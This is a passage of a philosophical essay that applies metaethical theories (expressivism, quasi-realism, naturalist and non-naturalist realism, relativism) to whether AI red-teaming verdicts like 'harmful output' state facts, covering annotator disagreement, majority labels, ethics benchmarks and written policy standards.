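If expressivists can make the logic work, they can also hope to keep the rest of ordinary moral talk. Blackburn calls this programme quasi-realism. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) describes it as an attempt to explain, using only noncognitivist means, every feature of moral practice that seems to involve belief. Truth appears to be the easy part, because on a minimal theory of truth, "It is true that the output is harmful" means no more than "The output is harmful", so anyone who can say the second can say the first.

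Quasi-realists need an answer to the Frege–Geach problem before they can use the minimal theory of truth, as an example from Dreier shows. Suppose people who greet each other with "Hiyo, Bob!" start saying "Bob is hiyo" for the same purpose. The new sentence is grammatical, and anyone can put "It is true that" in front of it, but nobody knows what "If Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about" would mean.

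People who think evaluations express attitudes also have to explain how a label can be mistaken. Ayer could account for some mistakes. A rater who took red paint for blood had a false belief, and correcting it might change her label. Ayer also thought that someone who condemns every act of a certain type must, to be consistent, condemn each example, and that whether something is an example is a question of fact. So he could also explain the mistake of a judge who misapplies his own criterion. But Ayer has to say that a judge who has the facts right and applies his standards consistently cannot be mistaken in his label.

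Quasi-realists think a verdict can be mistaken even if it expresses an attitude. For Blackburn, a rater who wonders whether her label is wrong is wondering whether her attitude would survive an improvement in her outlook. She might learn more, imagine the consequences more vividly, or notice that she treats similar cases differently. A rater who labels a crash diet acceptable might change her mind after spending a week on a ward for eating disorders. If she thinks that week improved her outlook, she can sincerely call her earlier label a mistake. Deciding that it did is itself a value judgment, but she makes it by standards she already has.

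Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), argues that this account explains most worries about error but fails for the most basic kind. A rater can say that someone else's attitude would survive every possible improvement and still be wrong. But she can't make sense of the thought that this might be true of her own attitude, because on this account, to doubt it is to worry that it would not survive. It seems smug to allow that everyone but oneself could be fundamentally mistaken. Blackburn and others have replied, and the dispute continues. It affects a red team's doubt about whether its deepest standards are right, but not most of its doubts about its labels.

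### Two annotators and a vote

Suppose Ana and another annotator, Ben, agree on every fact, including that the woman will never learn of the leak. Ana marks the output harmful and Ben marks it safe.

According to Ayer, annotators who give different labels have different feelings and do not contradict each other. He thought that arguments about values are really arguments about facts, and that people who still disagree once the facts are settled resort to abuse. Stevenson would allow that the annotators can disagree, because he distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in interest. The second kind occurs when one person favours something, another is against it, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude alone. This describes a quarrel well, but annotators usually work separately and may never see each other's labels.

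Gibbard's table handles the case better. Both annotators rule out the top row, but Ana keeps only the bottom left combination and Ben only the bottom right. Nobody could therefore accept both labels, even though Ana and Ben agree on the facts and have never met. So an expressivist can say that one of them is wrong, but she has to take a side to say which one.

Developers commonly avoid taking a side by counting votes and calling the winning label "ground truth". Stevenson's 1937 argument against defining "good" by majority approval applies to this practice. If "good" meant "approved by most people", a vote would prove what is good. He thought it no better to define "good" as what most people would approve of if they knew all about it, because this still treats "counting noses" as the final appeal. Someone with aristocratic views could deny that majority approval has anything to do with what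 is good, so Stevenson concluded that such a definition is democratic propaganda.

The argument applies to "harmful" too. In the test for harms to disabled people, a rater overruled by the fifth rater could accept that the result is the dataset's official label and still insist, without contradicting herself, that the response was harmful.

The majority label does record a fact about the raters. Ayer distinguished the ordinary use of "wrong" from a descriptive use, in which it means only that a certain society finds the conduct repugnant. Used descriptively, "harmful" would mean only that most of these raters objected. A quasi-realist who thought the raters well informed and sensitive to the right things could go further and treat the vote as evidence of harm, but in calling those things right she would be expressing her own standards. A company might also choose voting because it is fair,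 which is a good reason to adopt a label but doesn't make the label correct.

### Noncognitivism and value-free science

These views about moral language helped shape the ideal of value-free science. Franco, in *A History of Metaethics and Values in Science*, traces arguments like Stevenson's through three philosophers of science. Herbert Feigl wrote in 1950 that observation and experiment can in principle settle scientific disputes, but that people may disagree about ends however much they know. He thought they settle such disagreements by "persuasion, compromise, separation or coercion". Outvoting an annotator may be an example of one of these. Carl Hempel argued in 1960 that science can test whether an action achieves a given goal, but that calling the goal itself good expresses a standard and asserts nothing science could test.

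Ernest Nagel's 1961 version of the distinction comes closest to red teaming. He separated characterizing value judgments, which estimate how far something meets an assumed standard, from appraising ones, which approve or disapprove. A doctor who calls a patient anaemic has to judge whether the red cell count is low enough by a slightly vague standard, but she needn't disapprove of anything. Nagel admitted that social scientists use pejorative words such as "deceitful". He thought the two kinds of judgment were hard to keep apart in practice but saw no obstacle in principle. A defender of neutral verdicts could say the same about "harmful".

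Nagel claimed that his argument didn't depend on any theory of what moral judgments are. Robert Alexander replied in 1974 that it did, because philosophers like Foot think that some characterizations entail appraisals. Alexander tried to do without such a theory by arguing that a scientist's job is to describe, explain and predict, so she has finished it once she has stated the facts, even if an appraisal follows from them. Franco thinks this argument also has a hidden assumption, that the reasons for believing a claim are independent of the reasons for acting on it.

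In any case, Alexander's argument does not fit red teams well. If a company asks whether its chatbot produces harmful outputs but does not supply a standard for harm, a team that reports only what the outputs contain has answered only part of the question.

Quasi-realism undermines one of the reasons Franco describes for keeping value judgments out of science. Hempel and Feigl excluded them partly because they thought such judgments were neither true nor false. That reason fails if a quasi-realist can call "The output is harmful" true and can admit to having been mistaken about it. Matthew Brown, whose work prompted Franco's history, says that people who expect values to bring bias and wishful thinking into science assume that values are less open to reason than data are. Quasi-realists reject that assumption because they think people can improve their attitudes by learning and reflecting.

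The other support still holds, because on Gibbard's account facts alone don't settle a disputed verdict. When Ana and Ben learned that the woman would never find out, they ruled out one row of the table, but both columns remained. Two teams with different norms could therefore agree on a complete description of the leak and give it opposite labels, and a quasi-realist would expect each team to call its own label true.

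## What does a verdict say if there are evaluative facts?

Realists think a value judgment can be mistaken however many people share it. On this view, either Ana or Ben could be wrong about the leak, even if every other rater had chosen the same label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) compares moral disagreement, as realists understand it, to a dispute about whether the Earth is more than four thousand years old. In both disputes, one person believes a claim, the other denies it, and they can't both be right.

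For a realist, "evaluative" describes what a judgment is about and leaves open whether it states a fact. On this view, even the thinnest value words are about the world, and whether one truly applies depends on "how the world of objective values lies" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But realists disagree about what makes a verdict true and how anyone could know whether it is true.

### Harm as a natural fact

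The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) defines naturalists as realists who think that moral facts are natural facts. Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) gives a detailed example of such a view. People need food and medical care, and probably also friendship, cooperation, art, recreation and control over their own lives. The goods that meet these needs tend to support one another when people have them in moderation, and mutual respect, democracy and access to education help hold them together. Boyd calls the cluster homeostatic, a word biologists use for the way a body keeps its temperature steady. He proposes that goodness is this cluster and whatever sustains it.

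Boyd's account is easy to adapt to chatbots. An output would be harmful if it tended to deprive people of these goods or weaken what sustains them. Whether the leak harmed the woman might then depend on whether her need for control over her life includes control over who reads her records, even people she never hears about. Psychologists could make some progress on that question. It might also have no answer, because Boyd expects a cluster to have borderline cases, where a statement is neither true nor false.

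Boyd thinks observation plays the same role in ethics as in science, and he counts introspection, trained judgment and sympathy as observation. A rater's hunch that a reply is dangerous is like a physicist's hunch about an experiment, which carries some weight because of what she already knows. Both can go wrong if their background beliefs are too far from the truth. Boyd thinks people's beliefs about human needs were accurate enough to start from, much as seventeenth-century chemists could start from the belief that stable particles explain how substances behave, even though they were wrong about nearly everything else.

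Expertise in harm would then be mostly expertise about people. A nurse from an eating-disorder ward would have it, and so might a historian of bank runs. This expertise would also require sympathy, because people often notice that others are badly off by imagining themselves in the others' place. Boyd compares someone who lacks sympathy to someone with poor eyesight. But he accepts that a being could know all about goodness without caring about it, so a saboteur could read a list of harmful outputs as useful information.

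Railton (1986), in *Moral realism*, adds that facts about value can help explain what happens. For example, a doctor might say that three girls are in hospital because a diet plan was bad for them. This kind of realism brings a harm verdict closest to an ordinary finding. The verdict still wouldn't be value-neutral, since a judge has to start from some beliefs about what is good for people. Boyd would reply that chemists also start from beliefs about chemistry, and that people can test and correct both kinds of belief.

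### Facts of their own kind

Non-naturalists think that no natural fact, however complicated, is a moral fact. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) calls his version Robust Realism, on which some moral truths are perfectly objective and don't reduce to any other sort of truth. He defends it for thin judgments, but calling something "harmful" arguably includes a thin judgment, since whatever harms a person is bad for her. On this view, the label on the leak is true if the leak had certain effects and effects of that kind really are bad for someone. Ana and Ben agree about the effects, so they must disagree about whether those effects are bad.

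A survey of human needs couldn't settle their disagreement, because it would only add more natural facts, and it is hard to say what could. McDowell (1988), in *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, complains that intuitionists compare moral knowledge to perception without explaining how the supposed moral sense works. Nobody has described how a rater would perceive badness, as we can describe how light from the screen reaches her eyes. Enoch, who doesn't claim that moral truths are self-evident, argues for them mainly on the grounds that people can't sincerely deliberate about what to do without believing that such truths exist. A release committee that asks what it ought to do presumably assumes that some answers are better than others. Even if this argument works, it gives the committee no way to recognise a good answer, and Enoch admits that moral facts would be little comfort if nobody could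 know them.

On his account, people make moral mistakes because they reason carelessly, let their interests sway them, and fail or refuse to imagine another person's position. This suggests that a moral expert would do these things less. A toxicologist's training would help her predict what a poison does, but would give her no special authority on how bad that is.

### Harm that only a trained eye can see

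McDowell, who argued that an outsider could not learn a value word without grasping its point, rejects both the intuitionist and the expressivist accounts. Simon Blackburn had written that moral features are the parents of our sentiments for a realist, and their children for a follower of Hume. McDowell suggests that the two might be siblings, meaning that neither is the source of the other.

His example is comedy. Explaining "funny" as a projection of people's tendency to laugh may not work, because people also laugh from embarrassment, and to pick out the right kind of laughter one may have to say that it comes from finding something funny. If so, neither the feeling nor the feature can be explained before the other. Similarly, a rater may flinch both at a graphic first-aid answer and at instructions for causing the same wound, and she already needs the idea of harm to say which flinch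 has to do with harm.

Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response-dependent?*, summarises McDowell as treating moral qualities as dispositions "to elicit merited responses in appropriate agents". On this view, a harm label would be true if the output merited a certain kind of concern. A judge would find out whether it did by responding to the output and then testing her response against reasons, using whatever other ethical concepts survive criticism. She couldn't do this from outside every ethical point of view, but McDowell denies that she needs to.

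He does insist that people have to earn the right to call such judgments true, which requires being able to distinguish someone who has seen a reason from someone who has merely given in to pressure. Suppose a team trains its raters until they agree. The trainer might show them what a crash diet does to a girl with anorexia, and they may then learn to see a reason for their labels. But if she instead tells them that raters with unusual labels will lose their jobs, they learn only what to write, even though they could produce the same labels.

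Labels alone are therefore poor evidence of this kind of expertise. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the reasons people and language models give for their moral labels, and reports that models match people's labels well but draw on a narrower range of moral grounds. A model may object to an act because it is harmful, for example, when the human annotators object because it is a betrayal. Labelling forms can hide such differences because, Wang and colleagues argue, the design of the task limits which moral considerations raters can express.

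McDowell admits the risk of "bogus objectivity", in which people mistake their own sensibility for a superior one. In *Values vs. secondary qualities*, López de Sa (2006) raises a related problem about McDowell's answer to J. L. Mackie, who had argued that objective values would be too strange to exist. López de Sa thinks that on one reading McDowell keeps his realism but doesn't answer Mackie, while on another he answers Mackie but puts the realism at risk. Much seems to depend on what "merited" means. If a merited response is only one that people like us would approve of, merit isn't strange, but the value depends on us. If "merited" means something more, Mackie can ask what that is.

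### Disagreement without a method

Mackie also argued from disagreement. Moral codes vary between societies and between groups within them, and he thought different ways of life explain this better than the idea that everyone perceives the same moral facts, some more clearly than others.

Realists reply that much of the variation has other causes. Boyd thinks that agreement on all the non-moral facts would remove almost all the moral disagreement in ordinary life. Enoch finds it overwhelmingly unlikely that such agreement would remove all moral disagreement, since nobody expects to change a Nazi's moral views by teaching him the physiology of pain. He puts more weight on self-interest. People tend to hold moral views that suit their interests, and he says it would have been surprising if the American South had opposed slavery and the North had supported it. In red teaming, a developer with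 a launch date has a reason to judge outputs harmless, while a consultant who hopes for more work has a reason to judge them harmful. If their labels differ in the way their interests would predict, the difference is not evidence that there are no evaluative facts.

Ana and Ben have no such stake in the leak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a disagreement radical if it would persist in the best conditions human inquirers could hope for. A possible example comes from research on why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett traced the difference to a culture of honour brought by settlers from herding societies, where a reputation for retaliation discouraged cattle thieves. John Doris and colleagues tentatively argue that the moral disagreement between North and South might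 survive ideal conditions. If it did, two careful raters might never agree about a chatbot that advises a man to punch someone who insults him.

Boyd can say that some such cases have no answer. Enoch objects that this makes the disagreement harder to explain, because then both sides are mistaken. Ana's verdict of "harmful" and Ben's verdict of "safe" would both be wrong.

The lack of an agreed method is a more serious difficulty for a red team. Toxicologists who disagree about a slide can examine more tissue, but Ana and Ben have no obvious equivalent. Boyd thinks they do have a method, reflective equilibrium, in which they adjust their general principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. He argues that scientists work in much the same way. But the encyclopedia notes that descriptions of the method are vague, that philosophers disagree about whether to use it, and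 that it may be hard to tell whether anyone has used it competently. The philosopher Derek Parfit was more hopeful, because he thought people had not been doing secular ethics for very long. These replies may well be enough to defend the claim that one of the labels is correct, but they don't help a team that has to decide this month which one it is.

Naturalists also have trouble explaining some disagreements. Suppose one company calls outputs "harmful" when they cause injury or financial loss, and another also counts lost privacy. If a word refers to whatever property mainly governs its use, the companies may be talking about different properties, and they could both be right about the leak. Boyd answers that human wellbeing governs moral talk everywhere, despite people's many errors. *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane, 2026) discusses Timothy Williamson's answer that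 two such groups can still disagree about whose distinction is more natural. Perhaps they can, but safety teams probably aren't arguing about that.

### True by whose standard?

Relativists accept that both labels can be true, because they think a label is true relative to a standard, usually a community's. Ana's label is true by the standard of a community that prizes medical privacy, and Ben's is true by the standard of one that objects only to distress. Subjectivists instead think that each rater has her own standard and can hardly be wrong about it.

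Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) use this distinction in *Subjective Isms?* to criticise research on hate speech. When annotators disagree, researchers often conclude that hate speech is subjective and treat every label as valid. Cercas Curry and colleagues think this confuses hate with offence. Offence is personal. For example, an American is more likely than a European to be offended by a burning US flag. Sexism and racism are cultural, because they rest on stereotypes that a whole society knows about and that researchers can catalogue. "Women need to be protected" may offend nobody who hears it and still express a sexist stereotype.

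It follows that annotators can be wrong, and that some are better than others. Cercas Curry and colleagues cite a finding that white annotators were much worse than Black annotators at recognising anti-Black racism, and doubt that any guideline can make up for a lifetime of experience. So when a minority with relevant experience disagrees with the majority, the minority may be right. The researchers recommend labelling hate and offence separately, recruiting annotators with relevant experience, and letting annotators say when they lack it.

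This is good advice for red teams, whatever one thinks of relativism. The argument works best for the claim that a sentence contains a stereotype, which a visiting anthropologist could confirm without sharing anyone's values. It is harder to apply to the claim that the stereotype is hateful. If a society's norms also determine whether a stereotype is hateful, then women who call it hateful in a society that approves of it are mistaken. Cercas Curry and colleagues would surely not accept that. But if the women can be right when their whole society's norms say otherwise, something other than those norms must make them right, as realists hold. A chatbot also has users in many societies, so a team would have to choose whose norms to apply.

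### Can anyone benchmark ethics?

In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that a benchmark can't measure how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark combines a dataset with a metric, and the dataset has to supply the right answers. They discuss the Moral Machine, an online game in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Scoring a car by how closely its choices match the players' would measure only its agreement with the players. A company that advertised the car as more ethical would be assuming that there are moral facts and that the players' answers are a good guide to them. Philosophers dispute whether such facts exist, so the company isn't entitled to assume that they do.

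LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that a vision system can learn to recognise unicorns even though unicorns don't exist. They reply that pictures of unicorns are real and that people roughly agree on what counts as a unicorn. If there are no moral facts, data can record people's preferences and conventions, but not morality.

They also offer an argument meant to work even if realism is true. The world contains endlessly many situations, no dataset can cover all the rare ones, and a rare moral failure can be disastrous.

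Only part of this applies to a verdict like "harmful output". Some of the criticism concerns moral dilemmas, which philosophers design to have no right answer, and a request for help in poisoning a reservoir is not a dilemma. Also, whether or not there are moral facts, there are facts about what an output would do to people, so the argument challenges only the premise that these effects leave somebody worse off. Dataset makers who list "harmful" as the correct answer for the leak have taken Ana's side, and they can't defend that by calling the label ground truth. Strictly, the same is true for the reservoir, though there it makes no practical difference.

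The argument from rare situations doesn't affect a verdict on a single output, because the judge can see that output. It does count against calling a whole system safe, but the reason has little to do with ethics, since rare cases are also a problem for systems that recognise road signs. Showing that a system can produce harmful outputs is easier, because one example proves it.

LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, and saying whose values they are. They call values "unambiguously relative". That is true of what people value, but a realist would deny that what is valuable is relative. A red team can follow the recommendation without deciding whether the realist is right, for example by writing "harmful by the standards of our medical advisers".

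### Communities that nobody could tell apart

In *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, Streumer (2025) argues that one of the remaining disputes between realists and expressivists hardly matters. He compares expressivism with reductive realism, the view that every evaluative property is also a descriptive one. Critics often say that reductive realists are really relativists. Streumer starts with the version that seems most open to this charge. On this version, "wrong" ascribes the property of being disapproved of by the speaker.

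If "harmful" worked like this, Ana and Ben would both be right, since Ana disapproves of the leak and Ben doesn't. Yet people ordinarily think that at least one of them is mistaken, that either of them could be, and that the leak would be just as harmful if nobody thought so. Quasi-realists say that when Ana remarks that she could be mistaken, she expresses a further attitude, approval of being willing to change her mind if she learns more. Streumer's realist similarly treats the remark as a statement that is true if she has that attitude.

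He also changes whose disapproval counts, from the person who gives the label to the person who assesses it. Ana's label is true and Ben's is false when Ana assesses them, and the reverse holds when Ben does. Nobody finds both labels true, and a quasi-realist would predict the same pattern.

Streumer then imagines two communities that are alike except that expressivism is true in one and his version of realism is true in the other. Their members disapprove of the same things and call the same sentences true. If expressivists can solve the Frege–Geach problem, members of both communities also draw the same inferences. When asked, both say the leak is harmful because it exposed her records, not because they disapprove of it. Hardly anyone understands the question of which theory is true, and the few philosophers who do are divided in both communities. Streumer concludes that nobody could find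 out which community they lived in, and that the difference may be a question for linguists.

If he is right, a red team doesn't need to worry about whether its verdicts state facts of this reductive kind or express attitudes, and it can't learn which they do from its labels, agreement figures or annotators' explanations.

Robust realists such as Enoch would say that both communities lack facts about harm that don't vary with the assessor. In both, Ana's label can be accurate when she assesses it and Ben's can be accurate when he does, which robust realists deny is possible. Streumer suggests that whether it is possible may be the important question. It matters to red teams as well, because it determines whether a team that tells a developer "you are wrong about this output" can mean more than "you are wrong by our standards". Robust realists may also see the fact that the quasi-realist's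 moves are easy to copy as a sign that they never worked.

Streumer thinks that other reductive realists could argue the same way, but his two communities match so closely because both theories start from people's attitudes. Boyd's theory starts from human needs. If he is right, research on privacy could show that Ben has made a factual error about the leak. An expressivist would deny that research alone could show this. The disagreement matters to a team deciding whether to commission more research or just publish the standard its raters used.

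## Can a written standard turn the verdict into a factual finding?

If Ana and Ben's team publishes its standard, it can also change what it asks them to report. Suppose rule 7 bars the chatbot from revealing anyone's medical records without consent. Ana and Ben then only have to say whether the leak broke rule 7, not whether it harmed the woman. Since they agree on the facts, they will both say that it did. Even if Ben thinks the rule is too strict when nobody suffers, he can still report that the leak broke it.

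A written standard is probably the best hope for a neutral verdict. The team replaces "this output is harmful" with "this output meets criterion C", and all the value judgments go into the choice of C. The AILuminate benchmark works this way. It implements MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, under which automated judges label each response "violating" or "non-violating" according to written guidelines.

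### Meeting a standard without endorsing it

The classic defence of this strategy distinguishes characterizing a thing from appraising it. Nagel (1961), in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, argues that appraising depends on characterizing, but not the reverse. A vet can call a dog anaemic without having a view on whether anaemia is bad. But she can't consistently regret that the dog is anaemic unless she can establish, independently of her regret, that it is.

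Nagel was answering critics such as Leo Strauss, who thought social scientists could not do without value judgments. Strauss imagined a strictly factual account of a concentration camp that never used the word "cruelty". He argued that any reader would see that the acts were cruel, so the account would be "a bitter satire". Nagel conceded that people who call an act cruel are normally condemning it. But he pointed out that a physicist who calls a pump inefficient or a platform unstable also expresses disapproval, and nobody concludes that physics can't be neutral.

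The comparison with the pump isn't entirely fair. A physicist can replace "inefficient" with a ratio of useful work to energy used, but neither McDowell nor Elstein and Hurka think that analysing "cruel" would supply a value-free substitute.

A written standard avoids this dispute because the team can replace the word "harmful" with a neutral description of its own. The team doesn't have to find such a description in the word's meaning.

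### Speaking from a rulebook's point of view

A person can report that an output broke a rule without endorsing the rule. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described this common way of speaking about rules. *Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) quotes one of his examples, in which an Orthodox Jew who knows little Rabbinical law asks a Catholic friend, an expert on the subject, what he should do. The friend tells him, and both understand that the Catholic is not giving his own opinion of what the man really ought to do. In another example, a meat-eater at a dinner party warns a vegetarian friend, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat."

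Red-teamers could make what Raz calls detached statements, which say what someone should do under a standard the speaker need not accept. For example, a red-teamer who enjoys love scenes could tell a company with a family-friendly policy that its chatbot shouldn't have written one.

It is harder to say what a detached statement means. The obvious paraphrase is "If you intend to follow Rabbinical law, you ought to do this." McBride objects that anyone who has the intention could then conclude that he really ought to do it. By the same reasoning, a man who intends to be a serial killer would have a duty to murder several people. McBride therefore applies the "ought" to the whole conditional. Write I for "you intend to follow the rules", A for "you do what they require", and O for "you ought to make it the case that". He rejects the paraphrase on the left and accepts the one on the right:

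$$I \to O(A) \qquad\qquad O(I \to A)$$

A person can comply with the right-hand version by doing what the rules require or by giving up the intention to follow them. The would-be killer should obviously give up the intention. Similarly, if a red team finds that a company's chatbot should have refused under the company's policy, the company can retrain the chatbot or change the policy, and the red team has not recommended either.

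This version still includes the claim that people ought to act consistently with their intentions. That claim threatens neutrality no more than any other standard of logic does, and a team can avoid it by reporting only that the output broke the rule.

McBride mentions a more serious difficulty in passing. Finding out what Rabbinical law requires can involve hard questions of interpretation, and answering them may take moral judgment. If so, the Catholic expert has to do some moral reasoning on his friend's behalf, even though he doesn't accept the law.

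### Should value-laden claims stay as they are?

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova opposes this kind of rewriting in well-being research. She defines a mixed claim as an empirical claim about a cause or correlation in which at least one term is defined partly by a value judgment. An example is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being." "This jailbreak doubles the rate of harmful replies" is also a mixed claim, but a label on a single output is not.

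A follower of Nagel would turn such claims into conditionals. The claim about commuting becomes "If well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes are associated with lower well-being", which even someone who thinks satisfaction has little to do with living well can accept. Alexandrova replies that somebody still has to choose what comes after the "if". Members of a community disagree about what well-being means, so researchers can't settle the choice by adopting their community's definition. There are also too many definitions to try them all, including well-being as knowledge of God, and deciding which are plausible enough to study requires a value judgment.

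They could also leave the choice to philosophers or elected officials and deal only with the facts. Alexandrova's best argument is against this division of labour. Value questions keep coming up after a study has begun. Psychologists who define wellbeing as authentic happiness have to decide what counts as authentic, and those who study children have to distinguish healthy from unhealthy parental involvement. A laboratory could hire an ethicist for this, but she thinks that would waste what the scientists have learned about values from studying facts. For example, developmental psychologists believe that attachment is crucial to a child's wellbeing because they know how institutions harm orphans. A red-teamer who has read thousands of replies about dieting may likewise know more than the policy's writer about how such replies hurt people.

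In *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, a student journal article, Holroyd replies that Alexandrova conflates whether scientists should state their findings as conditionals with whether doing so would make science value-free. Holroyd thinks scientists should do this, but that it wouldn't make science value-free.

Holroyd gives the example of an economist who asks her subjects which class they belong to and finds that class predicts how much they save. If she reports only that class predicts saving, a colleague who thinks class depends on occupation may misuse the result. Stating the finding as a conditional, "if class is the class people say they belong to, then class predicts saving", prevents the mistake and prompts someone to test occupation as well. The economist can still defend her definition elsewhere in the paper. But she chose it partly to respect how people classify themselves, and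 Holroyd counts that choice as part of science. He attributes the opposing view to Peters, who wrote in 2020 that a defender of value-free science could place the choice before science begins.

Whether a verdict is neutral depends on how someone establishes it, so a red team doesn't need to settle where science begins. Choosing C is not a step in showing that an output meets C, any more than choosing centimetres is a step in measuring a table. Alexandrova's point about who chooses the definition therefore doesn't undermine the rewritten verdict. Her point that value questions keep coming up could seriously undermine it if they come up while a judge is applying C.

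Holroyd discusses a related objection from David Ludwig. Someone who studies whether religious people have more friends must define "religious" and "friend", and those definitions will contain further disputed words. Holroyd replies that scientists should still remove value judgments where they can, just as laws against theft are worth having even though they don't stop every burglary. This is a good reason to write standards, but it doesn't make a verdict neutral if one of the remaining value judgments decided it.

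### What harm is, and how to spot it

Some of the remaining work is purely factual, and separating a definition from its indicators helps to identify it. Researchers often measure children's wellbeing with an index that includes infant mortality, vaccination and school attendance. As Alexandrova says, these are signs that are supposed to accompany wellbeing, and none of the researchers pretends that wellbeing consists of them.

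The same distinction applies to harm. Suppose a team defines harmful dieting advice as advice that makes an eating disorder worse. This definition reflects a view about what is bad for people. The team's indicator is whether a reply sets a daily calorie target below some number. Whether the indicator identifies advice that meets the definition is a factual question. Clinicians could collect replies that their patients had read and check whether relapse followed those with low targets more often than the others. They might find that the worst replies praised hunger and contained no numbers. A critic could accept that finding and still think the definition too narrow, because crash diets are also bad for healthy people.

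Alexandrova notes that mixed claims can't fully meet the ideal of value-free science, because a definition rules out some findings in advance. For example, a psychologist who measures wellbeing with a life satisfaction questionnaire will never discover someone who is doing well but complains constantly. In her weaker version of the ideal, values may shape the measures, methods and required evidence but must play no further part in whether researchers accept the claim. A verdict under a written standard can meet that version.

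A definition can still rig the result. Anderson argues in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* that value judgments guide inquiry illegitimately when they drive it "to a predetermined conclusion". For example, if a company defined a harmful reply as one for which a court had already held it liable, its new chatbot would count as harmless before anyone tested it, because no court would yet have ruled on the chatbot's replies.

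Alexandrova thinks that even an impartial study can impose values on people who have good reasons to reject them, or contain values the researchers never noticed. For example, a UK Treasury economist once told a civil servant Alexandrova knew, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" Alexandrova also criticizes wellbeing indices whose makers never say what wellbeing is. A red team with a list of banned content but no account of harm has the same problem, because nobody can test whether the listed items are good indicators until the team says what they indicate.

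She recommends stating the definition, consulting the people affected when it is in dispute, and checking whether a result holds on rival definitions. Some results don't. A 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional wellbeing, so whether money makes people better off depends on which of the two is counted. In red teaming, advice to drink bleach would count as harmful on any definition a team is likely to consider, while the leak would count as harmful on only some. The team could then leave the "if" out of its verdict on the bleach. That verdict would still contain a value judgment, but one that hardly anybody has reason to reject.

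### Ten questions about politics

A small check by Chouldechova and colleagues helps show how often judges need value judgments to apply a written rule. An earlier study of jailbreaks had used 160 requests, each meant to break one of 16 kinds of rule in the usage policies of large AI companies. It reported success rates above 80 per cent for requests about political activities on two OpenAI models, despite the company's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. They concluded that complying would clearly break the policy in one case, clearly not break it in two, and be borderline in the other seven.

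One team read these ten requests, and it had already found similar problems in another category, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The explanations are more informative than the count because they show what kind of judgment each case required.

Much of the trouble came from the wording of the requests. "Can you generate campaign materials…" might be an instruction or a question about what the chatbot can do. Another request, for campaign emails, didn't say that the campaign was political. Meta's Llama 3 model offered three sample emails, two of which seemed to come from a company publicizing its flexible working and other initiatives. Sorting out such cases requires some care, but no moral or political values.

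The policy's wording caused other problems. Users were not to "perform or facilitate" political campaigning or lobbying. When a user asked for help building an AI system for lobbying, Llama 3 listed steps that were too general for a beginner to follow. An uplift trial could measure how much the steps help, but someone would still have to decide how much help counts as facilitating lobbying.

So far this is only vagueness, and Nagel admitted that "anaemia" is vague too. A vague word need not be evaluative, since people can disagree about where "tall" begins without approving or disapproving of anyone's height. But the judge has to put the lobbying advice on one side of the line or the other. Tossing a coin would be neutral, but if she wants a sensible answer, she will probably ask what the rule is for. The policy described the banned activities as ones that may "significantly impair the safety,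 wellbeing, or rights of others". To decide whether weak lobbying advice comes close enough to that, she has to consider which effects on people are bad and how bad they are, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

OpenAI has since specified, in its *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, that the ban covers "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. This helps, because whether a message supports a candidate is usually a plain fact, but a judge still has to decide how many messages count as "scaled". The company also describes its list of permitted and prohibited uses as "non-exhaustive examples", so a judge has to decide which examples a new case resembles. A birthday message to 10,000 of a senator's supporters resembles a campaign email in its reach and a greetings card in its content. To choose between them, the judge needs some idea of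 why the company objects to mass campaigning. McDowell's outsider had the same difficulty with new cases of cruelty.

Not every evaluative word in a policy causes this problem. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), since replaced, said that its rules set "a reasonable bar for acceptable use". A judge can apply the rules without asking whether the bar is reasonable, just as the Catholic expert can explain Rabbinical law without asking whether it is wise. The word "reasonable" matters more in a criterion like HarmBench's, which appeals to what most reasonable people want. A survey could establish what most people want, but not which of them are reasonable.

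A company could also let its own policy staff settle the hard cases. The judge would then report how the staff had ruled or would rule, which is a fact about the staff. But the staff could then never misapply the rule, because it would mean whatever they said it meant. If the rule means something more than that, judges still have to interpret it.

### Precise and pointless

A team can avoid all these difficulties by choosing a criterion with no vague or evaluative words, such as the hibiscus rule of Chouldechova and colleagues. But that rule would fail a chatbot for giving advice about pruning a hibiscus and pass one that explained how to make nerve gas.

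Chouldechova and colleagues use the example to separate two ways a test can go wrong. A test has a measurement error if the judge's labels don't match the criterion, and a conceptual gap if the criterion doesn't match what people care about. The hibiscus rule has no measurement error but a very large conceptual gap. They make a similar point about counting the sevens in a bicycle's serial number, which anyone can do accurately but which isn't a sensible way to compare bicycles.

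Many red teams look for refusals. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusing harmful requests, an assumption that other researchers increasingly question. A judge that searches for "I'm sorry" is almost as neutral as one that searches for "hibiscus", and much more useful, but it still counts the joke about the pizza-powered Tesla as a successful attack.

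To get from a rewritten verdict to the original one, a reader needs an extra premise:

1. The output meets criterion C.
2. Outputs that meet criterion C are harmful.
3. So the output is harmful.

A team that rewrites its verdicts asserts only the first line, that the output meets C. If C is "contains the word hibiscus", that line is a plain fact, but the second line, that any output meeting C is unsafe, is absurd. If C is "hurts people in ways that matter", the second line is hard to deny, but a judge needs values to establish the first. The choice of C determines which line contains the value judgment, but no choice removes it from the argument.

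### Where the rewriting works

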